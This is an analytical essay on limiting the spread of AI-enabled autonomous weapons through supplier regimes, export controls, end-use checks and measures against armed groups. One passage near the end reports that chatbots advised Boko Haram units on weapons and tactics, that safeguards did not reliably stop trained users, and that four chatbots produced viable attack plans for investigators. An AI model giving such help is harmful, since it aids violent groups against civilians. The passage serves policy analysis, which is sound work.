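Suppose an Italian company wants to sell drone autopilots to a customer in Asia. Italy and other supplier countries have agreed on lists of sensitive items, and the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) makes those lists binding in every EU country. If the autopilot is listed, the company needs a licence from the Italian government. Officials ask who will use the autopilots and for what, and the customer promises in writing not to resell them or use them for anything else. The officials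 can refuse the licence, or grant it and later visit the customer to check whether the autopilots are still there.

According to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the supplier groups that draw up such lists are informal bodies that decide by consensus. The groups cannot issue licenses or impose penalties, so national officials determine how strict a limit is in practice. Two of the groups matter for AI weapons.

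#### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the regime's threshold, a 500-kilogram payload carried 300 kilometres, to a Pentagon working group of June 1983. An expert at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The distance came from a map of Korea, the most compact region where the group expected such missiles. A launcher well behind the front line there would need a range of about 300 kilometres to hit targets well beyond it.

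Category I covers rockets and drones above the threshold and their main subsystems, including guidance sets and the related software. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items. They are even stricter about exporting factories, because a buyer with a factory can become a supplier. Category II covers parts and materials that also have other uses, and each government judges those exports case by case. Under a "no undercut" rule, if one member refuses to export an item, the others refuse too.

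The threshold misses small drones because it was designed for heavy, inaccurate missiles. It was meant to cover any missile that could land within 10 kilometres of its target, close enough for a nuclear warhead to devastate much of a city. A drone that steers itself into a lorry needs only a few kilograms of explosive and may fly only 10 kilometres. Iran's Shahed-136 flies much farther than 300 kilometres, but its warhead weighs tens of kilograms, so the presumption of denial doesn't apply to it either. SIPRI (2026) observes in its yearbook summary that better guidance is making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles. The regime covers autonomy software that belongs to a listed missile or large drone, but not a targeting model for a quadcopter.

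The United States has also relaxed its export rules for large drones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the United States began treating some drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II in 2020, and since September 2025 it has reviewed drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. Reuters (2025) reported that the later change cleared the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones. At the time, the Washington Institute (2025) could find no clear principles on which drones the United States would sell, or to whom. The Missile Technology Control Regime has 35 members. Israel and China are not among them, but NTI lists Israel as an informal adherent and notes that China has agreed to apply the guidelines.

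#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not China, Israel or Iran.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists cover software. The military list published by the UK government (2025), which follows Wassenaar's, has the heading "Military goods, software and technology". A company may therefore need a licence to email targeting software written for a listed weapon. But a general vision model doesn't need one merely because someone could use it for targeting. Wassenaar's general software note also exempts software in the public domain, which probably excludes most open-weight models from the controls.

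The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, but does not mention autonomy. Members were due to meet again in December 2026. Bromley and Maletta write that Russia has been vetoing new entries, and that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

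Governments have partly worked around the Russian veto by adding the blocked proposals to their own export control lists. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that in September the EU added some advanced computing chips, among other items, to its list. A buyer can still look for a member that has not yet adopted the proposals.

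#### The Arms Trade Treaty

The legally binding 2013 Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to assess the risk that an export will contribute to serious violations of humanitarian law, and to refuse the export if that risk is overriding. It applies to eight categories of conventional arms, including combat aircraft and missiles, and to their parts. An armed drone can count as a combat aircraft, but the treaty does not mention software, so a targeting model sent as a file would probably fall outside it.

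By August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). The United States and Russia are not among them. SIPRI's yearbook shows that the share of parties submitting the required annual report fell from 77% for 2019 to 68% for 2024. According to the yearbook, no binding instrument deals specifically with armed drones.

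### How many suppliers have to hold back

Suppose a state wants to buy an autonomous drone, and each possible supplier independently refuses with probability 0.95. With n suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.95ⁿ. In the last row, n is 66, the number of states that SIPRI identified as suppliers of major arms in 2021–25, although the 25 largest accounted for 98% of the exports.

| Possible suppliers | Chance that all refuse | Average number willing to sell |
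|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 66 | 3% | 3.3 |

For a 60% chance that all 30 suppliers refuse a sale, each would have to refuse with probability 0.983, assuming they decide independently. Real suppliers influence each other. Under the "no undercut" rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), one supplier's refusal makes others more likely to refuse, but a supplier whose competitors have all refused can charge more, which gives it a reason to sell.

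For hardware, the last column matters as much as the middle one, because even imperfect control can keep an arsenal small. If 28 or 29 of 30 suppliers refuse, the buyer gets only as many drones as the remaining one or two can spare, probably at a higher price. The seller can also stop delivering spare parts later.

Once one copy of a piece of software is public, restraint by its other holders no longer keeps it from anyone. Suppose 200 companies and laboratories have a suitable targeting model, and each has a 1% chance per year of publishing it or losing it to a thief. The chance that all of them avoid both for a year is only 13%. If each reduces its annual risk to 0.1%, the chance is 82% over one year but 37% over five.

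### Who exports and who builds at home

Trade statistics give only a rough picture of the drone market. SIPRI's export shares combine ships, aircraft, tanks and missiles, so a thousand cheap drones add little to a country's share compared with a frigate. Türkiye, Iran and Ukraine are not among the ten largest exporters, so none of them had a larger share than Spain, which ranked tenth with 2.3%.

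| Country | Share of major arms exports, 2021–25 | In Wassenaar? | Drone record |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6% | No | Exports armed drones, and its parts reach both Russia and Ukraine |
| Israel | 4.4% | No | Has built autonomous munitions such as the Harpy for decades |
| Türkiye | At most 2.3% | Yes | Makes the Bayraktar drones that Ukraine flew in February 2022 |
| Iran | At most 2.3% | No | Supplied Russia with Shahed drones and helped it build its own |
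| Ukraine | At most 2.3% | Yes | Builds mainly for its own forces |

CSIS argues that American restraint helped create some of these exporters. When the United States refused to sell large drones, Türkiye, Israel and South Korea built up their own industries, and China found new customers. According to CSIS, Ukraine had Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022 because of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Türkiye's Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the regime did not block its sale.

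But these countries also had wars to fight and their own reasons to want independence from foreign suppliers, and CSIS says only that the policy was "arguably" self-defeating. The MTCR was also not the only obstacle to arming Ukraine. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* also mentions the fear that Russia might capture the technology in large drones donated to Kyiv. CSIS credits the regime with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, but those programmes, unlike small drones, depended on a few suppliers.

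Ukraine is a large producer, but *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Kyiv has been wary of letting its companies sell abroad after years of struggling to arm about a million soldiers. Ukraine was also the world's largest arms importer in 2021–25, with 9.7% of the total.

#### China's controls on drone parts

Countries that build their own drones still depend on China for many of the parts. On 18 November 2026 Beijing tightened its export controls on drones and their components. Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) reports that the controls cover drones that can fly for at least three hours, and drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least 30 minutes and can take off and stay stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres per hour. They also cover specially designed autopilots,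 and electric motors of at least 3 kilowatts and 48 volts that meet certain other criteria. Exporters must name the end user and the intended use, and customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt the declaration.

Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet, expects China's rules to hurt Ukraine more than Russia, which can ask Beijing for approval. Some Chinese parts already reach Ukraine through intermediaries in Poland and the Czech Republic. China can use the rules to favour one side in a war as well as to prevent proliferation. Small attack quadcopters with lighter motors and flight times under half an hour would probably fall below most of the rules' thresholds.

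#### Which weapons suppliers can still withhold

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides autonomous weapons by how hard they are to obtain. Homemade systems use commercial parts and are the most likely to spread, but they are often fragile. Off-the-shelf military systems are being sold to anyone with enough money. "Boutique" systems, designed for a particular task such as attacking part of an enemy's nuclear deterrent, are the most destabilising, but only the wealthiest states can afford them.

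Supplier controls are most likely to work on boutique systems. A state developing an autonomous fighter aircraft would need test ranges, factories, trained maintenance crews and perhaps chips that can withstand the radiation from a nuclear explosion. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* suggests that intelligence agencies could look for these signs and governments could intercept the specialised parts. Agencies would have far fewer signs to look for if a workshop were adding a camera and a small computer to a commercial quadcopter.

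### Chips and models in 2026

The newest export controls on AI apply to large-scale computing and the most advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an American rule in force since 19 November, closes a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

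Washington has also applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). Such a withdrawal works only while the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls.

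China announced draft export controls of its own on 16 October. Law360's "China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies" reports that companies will have to register before exporting 40 more items in AI, biotechnology and solar power. AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026) reports that the proposed controls cover 23 AI technologies but exempt those already public through open-source releases.

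#### A state that needs only a small model

These limits on chips would barely hinder a state that wants its drones to recognise vehicles. Suppose a small vision model needs 8 billion arithmetic operations to process one image and three times as many to learn from it. Training it with 90 passes through a million images takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A single gaming graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations per second would finish in about 30 hours. The drone would then need 240 billion operations per second to process 30 images per second, which cheap consumer processors can manage. The state would more likely be short of combat recordings, and limits on chips do not affect their supply.

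The controls matter more to a state that wants large models for planning or intelligence analysis. They could also affect a state with few programmers that might use an advanced model to write and test its drone software. If that state lost access to the best American models, it could use an open-weight model instead, and would probably still finish the project with some loss of time and quality.

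China's rules on motors and autopilots may hinder a small drone programme more than the American rule on chips does, even though only the American rule is about AI. The Chinese rules would slow the production of larger drones but would not stop anyone from getting the software.

### Cheap autonomy against a stronger neighbour

Smaller states want these weapons partly for defence. A country with few soldiers and a large neighbour may be able to make up part of the difference with cheap drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several airbases deep inside Russia with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country over several months. SIPRI reports that, by some accounts, the attack damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

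Autonomy makes drones more useful to a small army because they need fewer pilots and can resist jamming. *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* adds that their low cost suggests they favour the defender, but says their uses are too varied for a firm conclusion.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat to their security. They would be unlikely to accept a rule against buying autonomous drones to guard the same borders. China has argued more broadly at the United Nations that export controls infringe developing states' right to share in technology. A SIPRI paper that notes this argument also describes China's own coercive use of such controls.

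The main argument against supplying smaller states with AI weapons is that their neighbours will respond. If one side buys autonomous drones, the other can buy them too, along with weapons to shoot them down. Both then spend more and have less time to react in a crisis. Outside suppliers can arm both sides. Harici, citing SIPRI's data, reports that Pakistan received 61% of China's arms exports in 2021–25 and India received 29% of Israel's. These figures cover all major arms, but the same pattern is no less likely for drones.

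The weaker side does not always gain. In 2020 Azerbaijan, which was richer and more populous than Armenia, won a war over Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of Turkish and Israeli drones. Cheap autonomy helps a weak state only if its stronger neighbour adopts it more slowly or has more to lose from it, as Russia did with its bombers.

Suppliers could respond by restricting some weapons more than others. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* proposes tiers like those that the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for chemicals. Guns that defend ships against missiles would be in the lowest tier, and weapons that use machine learning to attack people would be in a higher one. A supplier could sell a threatened state interceptors for shooting down drones but refuse to sell it drones that hunt soldiers. This would meet much of the state's defensive need and alarm its neighbours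 less. The tiers are harder to maintain for small drones than for guns fixed to ships, because a buyer could retrain a drone's software to attack something else.

Refusing to sell a weapon also has a drawback if the buyer can get one elsewhere. CSIS points out that Chinese drones come without the end-use restrictions that the United States attaches to its own. A state that builds its own weapon may test it poorly. That could justify selling it a more reliable model, though a government that wants to terrorise its own population might not care about a weapon's errors.

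### Checking exported software in the buyer's hands

Under the MTCR, the exporting government is responsible for verifying how the buyer uses a Category I item. For a missile, officials can visit the base and compare serial numbers. For software, they would want to know whether the buyer has copied it, moved it to another weapon, or removed a setting such as the requirement for an operator's approval.

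A seller has an advantage over inspectors from a rival power because it already knows the software and can examine what it sold without learning the buyer's programming secrets. The buyer mainly wants to hide where its drones are and how it uses them, and a well-designed check could avoid revealing most of that.

The seller could use several methods, each suited to a different promise:

- **Copying.** It could give each customer slightly different model weights, so that a leaked copy would reveal its source. This would help to assign blame after a leak, but someone who retrained the model might erase the difference.
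- **Moving the software.** It could encrypt the software so that it runs only on a particular drone's chip. *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* describes an imaginary fighter aircraft of 2050 whose software may be useless elsewhere because its designers tuned it to that aircraft's thrust and turning rate. If the control system were separable, a thief could carry it out on a hard drive. A small drone's vision model is much closer to the separable kind.
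- **Changing the settings.** During maintenance visits, its technicians could compare a hash of the installed code with the approved one, as Mittelsteadt proposes for inspections between rivals. It could also issue software licences that expire unless the buyer connects to its server.
- **Misusing the weapon.** The buyer could keep sealed records of its attacks, as Altmann and Gubrud suggest, and open one if the seller had good reason to suspect a breach.

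The reported use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya shows why records would help. A UN report said one of these drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in 2020. The manufacturer advertises an autonomous mode, but Türkiye denies that anyone used the drone that way, and outsiders have been unable to settle the question. A sealed record of the operator's order might have settled it, if the drone's users had kept one and were willing to open it.

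Buyers have good reason to resist such arrangements, because the seller can disable an army's drones in the middle of a war by refusing to renew their licence. SIPRI already finds "anxieties of dependence" among some of the United States' main clients. At the front, drones can't reliably connect to a server to renew the licence, and the seller's technicians can't inspect a drone that the enemy has captured. In 2011 Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 drone by jamming its communications and feeding it false satellite positions. The United States denies that Iran got it this way.

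A seller may not want to find a violation, because punishing the buyer could drive a customer or an ally to a less strict competitor. China's new rules set penalties for anyone who uses a drone part for an undeclared purpose, but its customs officers mostly see declarations and shipments, not how the parts are used at the front.

End-use checks on software should therefore work best for expensive weapons that the buyer cannot keep flying without the seller's parts, technicians and updates, because a buyer that breaks its promise risks losing the use of the whole fleet. They should work less well for cheap drones, because the buyer can replace a few thousand of them from another supplier and keep the software.

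## Keeping AI weapons from armed groups and individuals

An armed group cannot join an arms control treaty. It generally declares no bases and admits no inspectors, and the government it is fighting usually treats it as a criminal organisation already. Limits on its weapons therefore have to apply to the states that arm it, the shops that sell it drones, the banks that move its money and the armies whose depots it might raid. The police are mostly responsible for keeping AI weapons from individuals.

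Armed groups and individuals also differ greatly. The Houthis are closer to a small state than to a gang, because they govern much of Yemen's population and have Iran as a patron. Their arsenal depends largely on Iran, so checks on retail buyers do very little to stop them. A lone attacker buys from the same shops as everyone else and has no patron for other states to pressure.

### What a group could obtain

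An armed group can realistically hope for only two of RUSI's three classes of autonomous weapon.

| RUSI's class | Examples | Could an armed group get it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Hobby drones with open-source recognition software | Yes, without outside help | Low in small numbers, a real problem in large ones |
| Military off the shelf | Israel's Harpy, China's Blowfish A2 | With money, a patron or a lucky capture | Higher, because the weapons are more capable |
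| Boutique | Uncrewed combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets | Almost certainly not | Very high, especially if aimed at a nuclear deterrent |

RUSI argues that homemade AI weapons require little skill to build, citing cat owners who made flaps that lock when a camera detects the cat carrying prey. One of them learned to program in order to do it. RUSI infers that a fighter could adapt similar software to recognise an enemy's vehicles, particularly where the enemy uses only a few types. The comparison makes the job look easier than it is, because errors in a weapon are far more serious and may kill the people who launched it.

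A group also needs a reason to adopt AI weapons. RUSI calls this the "adoption advantage", meaning what a new weapon offers a particular user over the weapons it already has. Groups fighting for survival will try unproven technology sooner than an army would, and they have fewer procedures to slow them down. But they also tend to adopt it haphazardly and get less out of it.

RUSI considers Iran the greatest risk for factory-made weapons because it develops drones and gives them to its allies. In *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, Chertoff (2018) wanted the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports of autonomous weapons to keep them from armed groups. Such controls could restrict factory-made weapons but would hardly affect homemade ones.

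### What groups did with drones in 2025 and 2026

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counted 469 armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in the five years to December 2025, 58 of them for the first time that year (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). The count includes gangs and cartels as well as insurgents, and a group that used one drone once counts as much as a group that attacks every week. The attacks are much more concentrated, with more than 90% in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

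Armed groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, have learned to use drones quickly. In September 2023 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia in Mali, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, according to ACLED data reported in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The total is 235 when attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, and its predecessors are included. Experts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them.

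Skills also spread to armed groups. An FLA spokesman said that Ukrainians trained the group's pilots on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, about ten months before its first drone strikes. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. UN experts say the Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis are working with two groups in Somalia.

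The Guardian reported that ACLED counted 38 drone attacks in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defence ministry counted 61 and 333. Both counts rose, but the size of the increase is much less certain because the ministry's total for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's. The attacks also spread from 12 municipalities to 41.

A state that buys AI weapons and also backs an armed group could pass the weapons on, and the war in Sudan shows how this might happen. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) gives ACLED's estimate that drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025. Both sides fly drones, so the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces did not cause all these deaths. ACLED says that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the paramilitaries. The Emirates deny this. RUSI notes that a Chinese company reportedly sold the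 Emirates the Blowfish A2, an armed drone with software for finding targets, though nothing suggests that a Blowfish reached Sudan.

### Pilots still choose the targets

Almost all of this record concerns drones with human pilots. There appears to be no confirmed case of an armed group using a weapon that selected its own target.

The attack closest to a swarm in the Sahel also relied on human pilots. On 11 March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones, flown by 18 pilots, in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) call this the region's first swarm by an armed group, but by that they mean a large coordinated launch, not drones that communicate and act by themselves. A Russian air defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones, though that count comes partly from partisan sources. Satellite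 images taken the next day showed no major damage.

Some of these drones may have had software that helped with the last part of the flight. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a video in which a drone "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, and Lyammouri and Milnes mention FLA pilots adjusting "the lock" after a first hit. Even if the lock relied on a trained model, the pilot still picked the vehicle.

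The most often cited case is the disputed use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020. Stuart Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, treats this as a delivery of autonomous weapons to non-state actors, but the forces that reportedly used them fought for the UN-recognised government in Tripoli. A weapon may also have an autonomous mode that nobody has switched on, as The National Interest observes of Russian weapons in Ukraine. Investigators who find such a weapon in an armed group's hands would face the same uncertainty about whether the group had used that mode.

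Armed groups use AI, mainly for advice. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria, who said that both main factions had special units that asked chatbots about weapons and tactics. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the study did not measure how much the advice helped. Rida Lyammouri also said that groups in the Sahel use offline AI tools with their drones, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* The tool named in the article is a language model for searching and writing, so this is not evidence that the drones choose targets.

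### What states, companies and police can do

#### Making acquisition a crime

The UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 is the obvious model. The Council adopted it in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It binds every UN member, including states that have never joined the relevant treaties. They must:

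- give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
- make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons, or to help others do so;
- account for and guard the related materials, and control their export.

The resolution counts individuals as non-state actors. It covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it does not cover a quadcopter carrying an ordinary explosive.

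A similar resolution could oblige states to outlaw the possession of autonomous weapons by anyone acting without a state's authority. Defining the offence would be harder than it was in 2004, because millions of people own a camera drone and anyone can download a vision model, whereas hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own enriched uranium. The offence would therefore have to require a finished weapon or proof of intent. Many countries already punish people who arm a drone, so the new duty would add most where the law is weak or does not cover those who knowingly supply the software.

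More than 180 states have reported to the Security Council on how they carry out Resolution 1540. Their reports show that laws exist, but not that the laws have stopped anyone from obtaining weapons. No armed group has obtained a nuclear weapon since the resolution was adopted in 2004, but this doesn't show that the resolution worked, because no armed group had one before then.

Iran's arming of the Houthis is better evidence of what happens when a patron ignores a binding rule. The UN Security Council has banned arms supplies to the Houthis since 2015, and in 2023 Britain gave the United Nations evidence that Iran was sending them advanced weapons. A new resolution would give other states a legal basis for seizing shipments, but it would probably not persuade Iran to comply.

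#### Guarding stockpiles

Armies have to keep their own weapons from being stolen or captured. In April 2026 the FLA briefly captured an intact control station for Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones at Kidal, in northern Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes note that the group had attacked drone control equipment at the same site six months earlier, when the only visible protection was a fence. A control station has limited use without aircraft and a trained crew, but an autonomous drone needs less additional equipment and crew training. It may also carry model weights that its captors could copy.

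The closest precedent is the effort to secure shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Since 2003 an American programme has helped other countries destroy about 40,000 of them, so that they can no longer be stolen. But the programme depended on governments that controlled their depots. When Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in Libya in 2011, looters reached many of its missiles before anyone could secure them.

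Software locks could help if an armed group overran a base, because the captured weapons could be disabled remotely. Buyers resent remote disabling, but they would welcome it in this case. These measures don't apply to homemade weapons, which never pass through a depot.

#### Checking customers and tracing parts

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants all manufacturers of civilian drones to know who their customers are. He also wants intelligence services to look for people who stockpile components or set up assembly lines. Manufacturers and retailers would do most of the checking, and customs officers and police would follow up.

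He does not offer evidence that the checks work, but they seem likely to work better for large orders than for small ones. RUSI thinks armed groups probably could not buy and convert very large numbers of drones without leaving a "significant footprint". Shops in the European Union already have to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that could be made into explosives, so such checks are at least practical for retailers.

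Investigators can also trace weapons recovered from the battlefield back to their suppliers. In 2016 the British organisation Conflict Armament Research published an investigation that linked more than 700 components from Islamic State bombs to 51 companies in 20 countries. The companies had mostly traded legally, and the parts were diverted further down the supply chain. The same approach could work for drones, because their motors and circuit boards often carry serial numbers. Tracing cannot prevent the first attack, but it can help close the supply route before the next one. It is of little use against software, which has no serial number and can be passed on without smuggling.

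#### Limits built into civilian drones

Russell recommends that manufacturers program drones not to fly in certain areas (geofencing) and fit a hardware switch that lets someone disable them remotely. He also wants the makers of remotely piloted military weapons to keep the onboard computer separate from the firing circuit, so that a software change alone could not make the weapon autonomous.

In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market, used geofencing to block its drones from flying over parts of Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State's drone attacks declined later that year, but the group was also losing Mosul, its largest city, so the decline is weak evidence that the block worked. In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing most of its no-fly zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead. A regulator could make such limits compulsory, but they would discourage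 careless and impulsive users more than an organised group, which can get drones built without the limits.

#### Following the money

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Banks and payment companies do much of this work by reporting suspicious transactions.

Drones are a hard case for them because they are so cheap. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the FLA needed about 180 training drones to prepare for the attack at Gao. If each cost $500, in line with Corey-Boulet and colleagues' figure of a few hundred dollars, the FLA would have spent $90,000 on them. That might draw attention if it went through a single account, but not if smugglers took cash. Chatbot subscriptions are even cheaper, and HSToday reports that contacts outside Nigeria helped Boko Haram's factions manage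 paid accounts on several platforms.

Financial rules seem more promising against the networks that supply a whole war, as in Sudan, because the sums are larger and the companies involved have assets to freeze. It is unclear whether such rules have ever kept drones from an armed group.

#### Deciding which models to publish

AI developers can publish a model's weights or keep them on their own servers. They can also release a model in stages, beginning with a weaker version or a limited set of users, and watch for misuse before going further. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. The company reported no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the delay was useful or that the model was never very dangerous.

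*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making this approach general. Developers would assess each model's risks and release it as openly as the results allowed, instead of choosing between fully open and fully closed. The paper found large differences in safety practice between developers and countries, and no common standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. One developer's caution therefore achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model.

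The models most relevant to autonomous weapons are small ones that recognise vehicles or people. Developers published such models years ago and cannot withdraw them by restricting future releases. Staged release matters more for large models that might one day write and test a weapon's software for people who cannot program. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how jihadist groups adopt technology, name open-source models among the problems that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

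Keeping the weights private is not enough. The chatbots that former Boko Haram members named included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on their developers' servers. Safeguards did not reliably stop trained users, and *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that four leading chatbots recently produced viable attack plans for US government investigators. But developers can still close accounts or improve safeguards on their own servers. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, does not expect AI to transform terrorism overnight.

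#### Stopping drones in flight

Armies, police forces and the owners of mines or airports can defend against drones regardless of where the drones came from or who wrote their software. These defences make the weapons less worth acquiring, although they do not limit who can get them.

Lyammouri and Milnes studied 245 incidents in the Sahel between September 2023 and July 2026 and found that defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten. In their simulations of attacks on military bases, mines, pipelines and towns, a combination of sensors, jammers and interceptors reduced expected losses by 48 to 89%, depending on the site. It stopped about 90% of standard drones, but only about half of those that resist jamming. Cheap smoke grenades reduced casualties by 17 to 25%.

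These results come from a model that relies heavily on Ukrainian data, which Lyammouri and Milnes adjusted for the Sahel. They also identify two weaknesses in the defences that matter for autonomous weapons. A well-equipped site keeps about six interceptors ready, far fewer than the 25 drones that flew at Gao. When fighters attack on the ground at the same time, stopping the drones hardly lowers casualties if the defenders have only equipment they can carry.

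### Is control futile once the code is public?

Many people doubt that any of this is worth the trouble. Their argument has four premises:

1. The software for an autonomous weapon is public, or soon will be, and nobody can recall it.
2. The drones and small computers that run it are on sale everywhere.
3. A group that has both can make a weapon that works.
4. A control that cannot stop every such weapon is not worth having.

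Russell accepts the premise about software, writing that once someone has adapted civilian drone software for killing, there is "no practical way to prevent the spread of this code". *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay prompted by UN talks in 2016, had already gone further. It supports a ban but argues that the weapons would be easy to assemble from civilian technology, so their spread to non-state actors "cannot be effectively stopped". The premise is sound for software that recognises common objects, but weaker for battle-tested software, which armies have reason to keep secret.

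The premise about hardware holds for ten drones but not for ten thousand. Lyammouri and Milnes think that a shortage of drones, more than a shortage of skill, keeps the Sahel's armed groups from doing greater damage. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024 by mobilising its industry, and these groups have no industry or state sponsor on that scale. But some of Ukraine's drones could be diverted to such groups. One in a thousand of that year's drones would be 2,200, almost 90 times as many as the FLA flew at Gao.

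The software for AI weapons has been available for years, but there is still no confirmed case of an armed group making a working one. Turning code and parts into a working weapon may be harder than claimed, or groups may be satisfied with piloted drones. The second explanation is less reassuring because it would no longer hold if defenders became much better at jamming, which autonomous drones can resist.

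Russell mainly disputes the last premise. He concedes that there is no obvious way to stop people from making a few autonomous weapons at home, but argues that these would differ little from a few piloted drones. He expects deaths in the worst attacks to rise from tens to hundreds. He sees the real danger as a swarm that could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions, so he thinks states should aim to prevent very large numbers of weapons. He compares this with nuclear rules, which limit how much uranium a person may hold, and with the inspections that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

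Autonomy matters to his argument because it removes the need for pilots. At the ratio the FLA used at Gao, 3,000 drones would need about 2,160 pilots. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the 18 pilots at Gao needed roughly 8,600 hours of training, so 2,160 pilots would need about a million hours. No armed group could easily provide that much training. A group with autonomous drones would not need to, but it would still have to obtain all 3,000.

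Large purchases are also easier to notice. Suppose each drone that a group buys has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an investigation. The chance of an investigation is then 1% for a group that buys 10 drones, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and real purchases are not independent, but even weak checks become effective when a buyer has to pass them thousands of times.

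Russell's figure of millions of deaths assumes weapons with specialised chips, each a few centimetres across, so that a million would fit in a shipping container. Nobody has shown that an armed group could mass-produce them. His nuclear comparison also makes control look easier than it is, since very few people buy uranium, while farmers, film crews and hobbyists buy drones in huge numbers.

His approach also does little to prevent assassination, which needs only one weapon. Russell expects assassinations to become more of a problem, because a drone without a radio link is harder to jam or trace. RUSI cites the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 as an example of how a single killing can have enormous consequences. Customer checks will almost always fail to stop a lone assassin, and bodyguards and police informers will probably matter more than arms control.

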